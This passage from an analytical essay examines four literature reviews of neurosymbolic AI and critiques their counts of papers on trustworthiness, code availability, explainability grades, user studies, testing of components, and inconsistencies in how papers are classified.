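The label is also broad. The work that Colelough and Regli discuss under it includes a method for keeping summaries factually accurate and a test of how well AI understands the jokes in New Yorker cartoons. Such research does not test whether dividing a system into modules makes it more trustworthy.

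This count measures how much attention researchers give the topic. It would still be 28% if all 44 papers had found that hybrids were no easier to understand than other systems. It is also hard to tell whether 28% is low, because the review gives no comparable figure for research on purely learned systems. Colelough and Regli call it a notable gap, which is reasonable given how often advocates cite trust as a reason for building hybrids. They also start from the position that neurosymbolic AI is "the best way forward", so they did not set out to test that claim.

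Michel--Delétie and Sarker searched conferences that had published more than 10,000 papers in two years. They first looked for words such as "logic", "rule" and "concept" in the titles, then for words such as "trust", "fair", "safe" and "interpretable" in the papers. Of the 54 papers they selected, 52 were about interpretability, which they treat as the same as explainability. One was about fairness, one was about safety, and none was about privacy.

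Part of this imbalance comes from the selection rules. Michel--Delétie and Sarker left out papers mainly about robustness because they found it hard to separate robustness from performance. This excludes work such as Gürel and colleagues' use of rules to make road-sign recognition harder to fool. But the search terms did cover fairness, privacy and safety, so the near absence of papers on those subjects is better evidence of a gap in the research.

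None of the four reviews has a category for repeatability or predictability, so they cannot show how often researchers have tested those parts of the 2021 claim.

### Whether others can run the code

The requirement for public code excluded 225 (57%) of the 392 papers that had passed the first screening. Colelough and Regli made an exception for papers on metacognition, a system's ability to monitor its own reasoning, because they found no code for any of them. The final set includes eight of these papers, so the share of the 392 with public code may be closer to 41% than to the 43% that the main count implies.

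Missing code makes a reported result harder to reproduce. Another team would have to rebuild the learned module, the symbolic module and the interface from a description, and small details can change the result. In the stopping-car example, a paper might give the rule but omit the threshold below which a score such as "pedestrian 0.4" counts as false. Another team could then write the rule correctly and still get different results.

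Public code doesn't guarantee reproducibility either. Colelough and Regli checked whether code existed but do not report running it. Reproducing a result may also require the training data, the trained network and the right versions of other software. Missing code isn't evidence for or against repeatability. Without a comparable count for purely learned systems, the 57% doesn't show that hybrids are worse in this respect, but it is a reason not to assume that research on hybrids is reproducible.

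The requirement probably also made the final 158 papers less typical of the field. Companies often keep their products' code private, so the requirement likely excluded some systems in commercial use.

### What counts as explainable

Zhang and Sheng gave each design one of five grades, based on whether people can read the representation that connects the network to the symbolic part and whether they can follow how the system reaches its decision.

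| Grade | Connecting representation and decision process | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Neither is readable | 74 |
| Medium-low | Both are partly readable | 110 |
| Medium | One of the two is fully readable | 3 |
| Medium-high | Both are fully readable | 1 |
| High | The network and the logic share one representation, and the decision process is readable | 3 |

Of the 191 studies, 184 (96%) received one of the two lowest grades. Zhang and Sheng conclude that the gains in explainability from symbolic methods are less evident than people had imagined.

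Their criteria are strict, however. They give a low grade to a system that Marconato and colleagues designed to learn a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. The system uses a network to recognise concepts such as digits, colours and shapes, then applies explicit rules to work out the answer. Zhang and Sheng acknowledge that the rules are explicit, but the grade is low because people cannot read the internal settings of the network that recognises the concepts. By the same reasoning, the stopping car would also get a low grade, even though an engineer can read "red light 0.7" at its interface.

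The grade therefore depends largely on the learned module, which is a useful reminder that a readable rule does not make a whole system readable. But a grade that ignores a readable interface doesn't account for how the interface helps people find faults.

The three most explainable systems on this scale also raise a problem for the argument from separate modules, because in each of them the network and the reasoner are the same thing. They use Logical Neural Networks, in which each neuron stands for part of a logical formula, so nothing has to be translated between network and reasoner.

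The high grade may come from the kind of input rather than the lack of separate modules. Two of the three systems learn rules from facts that are already in symbolic form, so they avoid the hard step of recognising things in images or text. Another system in the review puts a Logical Neural Network behind a deep network that extracts features from text, and it gets only a medium grade.

Zhang and Sheng graded the systems from descriptions of their designs and did not test whether people understood the systems. A low grade is a judgment about what someone could inspect, and does not show how well a doctor or an engineer would manage with the system in practice.

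### How often researchers test their explanations

Michel-Delétie and Sarker cite five papers that evaluate explanations with user studies. If that list is complete, about 9% of the 54 papers tested their systems with people, although trustworthiness was a central aim of all of them. The studies followed no common standard, so their results are hard to compare.

Tests of faithfulness were uncommon too. Michel--Delétie and Sarker report that researchers seldom assess how well an explanation matches the way the system reached its decision, and that readers usually have to study the method in depth to judge this. They classified 34 of the papers by when the explanation arises. In 24, part of the decision process was itself meant to be understandable. In 8, the system produced an explanation after or alongside the decision. They doubt that explanations produced after or alongside the decision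 contribute to trustworthiness at all, because a plausible justification can hide a fault.

Stan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a larger and more recent collection. They describe studies with human participants as "scarce" and evaluation methods as "heterogeneous". Although they recorded how each study evaluated its system, they do not report in the article how many studies used human participants or measured faithfulness. Readers therefore cannot tell whether "scarce" means 2% or 15%, or whether the share has risen since 2017.

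Their tables of applications sometimes give a description of a system in place of test results. For a system that helps with emergency diagnosis, the reported evidence is "Transparent triage logic consistent with expert criteria". For one that plans diagnostic steps for individual patients, it is pathways with "legible transitions". Both phrases describe what the system produces, not whether doctors made better decisions with it or noticed more of its mistakes.

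Stan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that in many critical applications the gains in trust, safety and compliance outweigh a slight loss of performance. They may be right, but their counts cannot support this judgment, since so few of the studies involved people. Elsewhere they are more cautious and point out that a symbolic form alone does not make an explanation understandable, because a rule can be too long or poorly presented. They recommend that researchers report faithfulness alongside accuracy, and that systems for high-stakes use be tested with users or auditors.

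### Testing parts and testing whole systems

*A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines the step on which the modular argument depends most. It reviews methods and examples rather than counting papers. It finds that existing techniques are partly sufficient for checking the learned and symbolic parts separately, but that few frameworks test a neurosymbolic system as a whole.

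Separate checks are attractive because each can suit its module. For DeepProbLog, Renkhoff and colleagues suggest testing the digit-reading network with deliberately altered images and checking the rules with a standard method from logic. Neither check would reveal that a programmer had passed two values in the wrong order.

AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, is harder to test, even in parts. Its search depends on a network that judges positions, and engineers would need positions with known correct judgments to test that network. Since the program plays better than any person, a disagreement with a human expert could be the expert's mistake. Renkhoff and colleagues conclude that no existing test framework would suit it. Separate modules therefore do not make testing much easier if nobody can write a specification for one of them.

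The survey also contains an example of confusing readability with correctness. It lists six papers that use symbolic methods to verify or validate a learned component. For three of them, the stated benefit is that the method "improves validity by increasing the interpretability". A readable program can be easier to validate, because people can compare it with what they want it to do, but it becomes more valid only if they find and correct a mistake.

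### Where the reviews disagree

Reviewers do not agree on which systems count as neurosymbolic. According to Michel--Delétie and Sarker, *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) highlights how hard it is to classify papers as neurosymbolic, because the term is so ambiguous.

The results on explainability seem to conflict. Zhang and Sheng rated only 7 of 191 studies (about 4%) above medium-low, whereas Michel--Delétie and Sarker classified 24 of 34 (71%) as explainable from the inside. Most of the difference probably comes from the criteria. Michel--Delétie and Sarker required only that part of the decision process be structured and understandable, while Zhang and Sheng marked systems down for the opaque part. The stopping car could therefore count as a success in one review and a failure in the other, even if the reviewers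 agreed on how it works. Michel--Delétie and Sarker also selected papers that aimed at trustworthiness, so their share should be higher even under the same criteria.

Reviewers sometimes classify the same paper differently. For example, Chen and Forbus published a system in 2021 that detects relations between objects in images by combining deep learning with reasoning by analogy. Michel--Delétie and Sarker classify it as explainable from the inside because an interpretable algorithm identifies the relations. Stan and colleagues list it among methods that extract an explanation from a network after training. Only the first label implies that the explanation is faithful.

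Classification can also vary within a single review. Stan and colleagues sort their 273 studies into 79 that extract symbols from a trained network, 71 that add symbolic knowledge during training, and 123 hybrids, whose symbolic part is used whenever the system runs. They list Logic Tensor Networks, the technique for which d'Avila Garcez and Lamb used the phrase "communicating modules", among the hybrids. But when they compare their categories with Kautz's six types, they place layers of this kind with knowledge added during training. The difference matters because the argument from separate modules does not cover rules used only in training.

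Some of the studies may not belong in the collection. The category for knowledge added during training includes ReFT, a way of adapting language models by changing their internal vectors, which has no obvious symbolic part. Stan and colleagues discuss a different coding error, which they corrected, and expect that anyone who repeats the review will have to look for more.

Their percentages also describe a deliberately varied sample, so the finding that 45% of the studies are hybrids is not an estimate of how common hybrids are in the field. The reviewers removed duplicates and kept only papers from leading journals and conferences, which left 3,749. A program grouped these into 58 topics and picked 535, slightly favouring papers that differed from others on the same topic. The reviewers included 262 studies after reading full texts and added 11 that experts had suggested during peer review.

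Two reviews with different searches and periods both found that researchers rarely test explanations with people, so this conclusion depends less on these choices. It may be going out of date, however, because three of the four reviews stop in 2024 or earlier, before recent experiments such as the one by Palod and colleagues.
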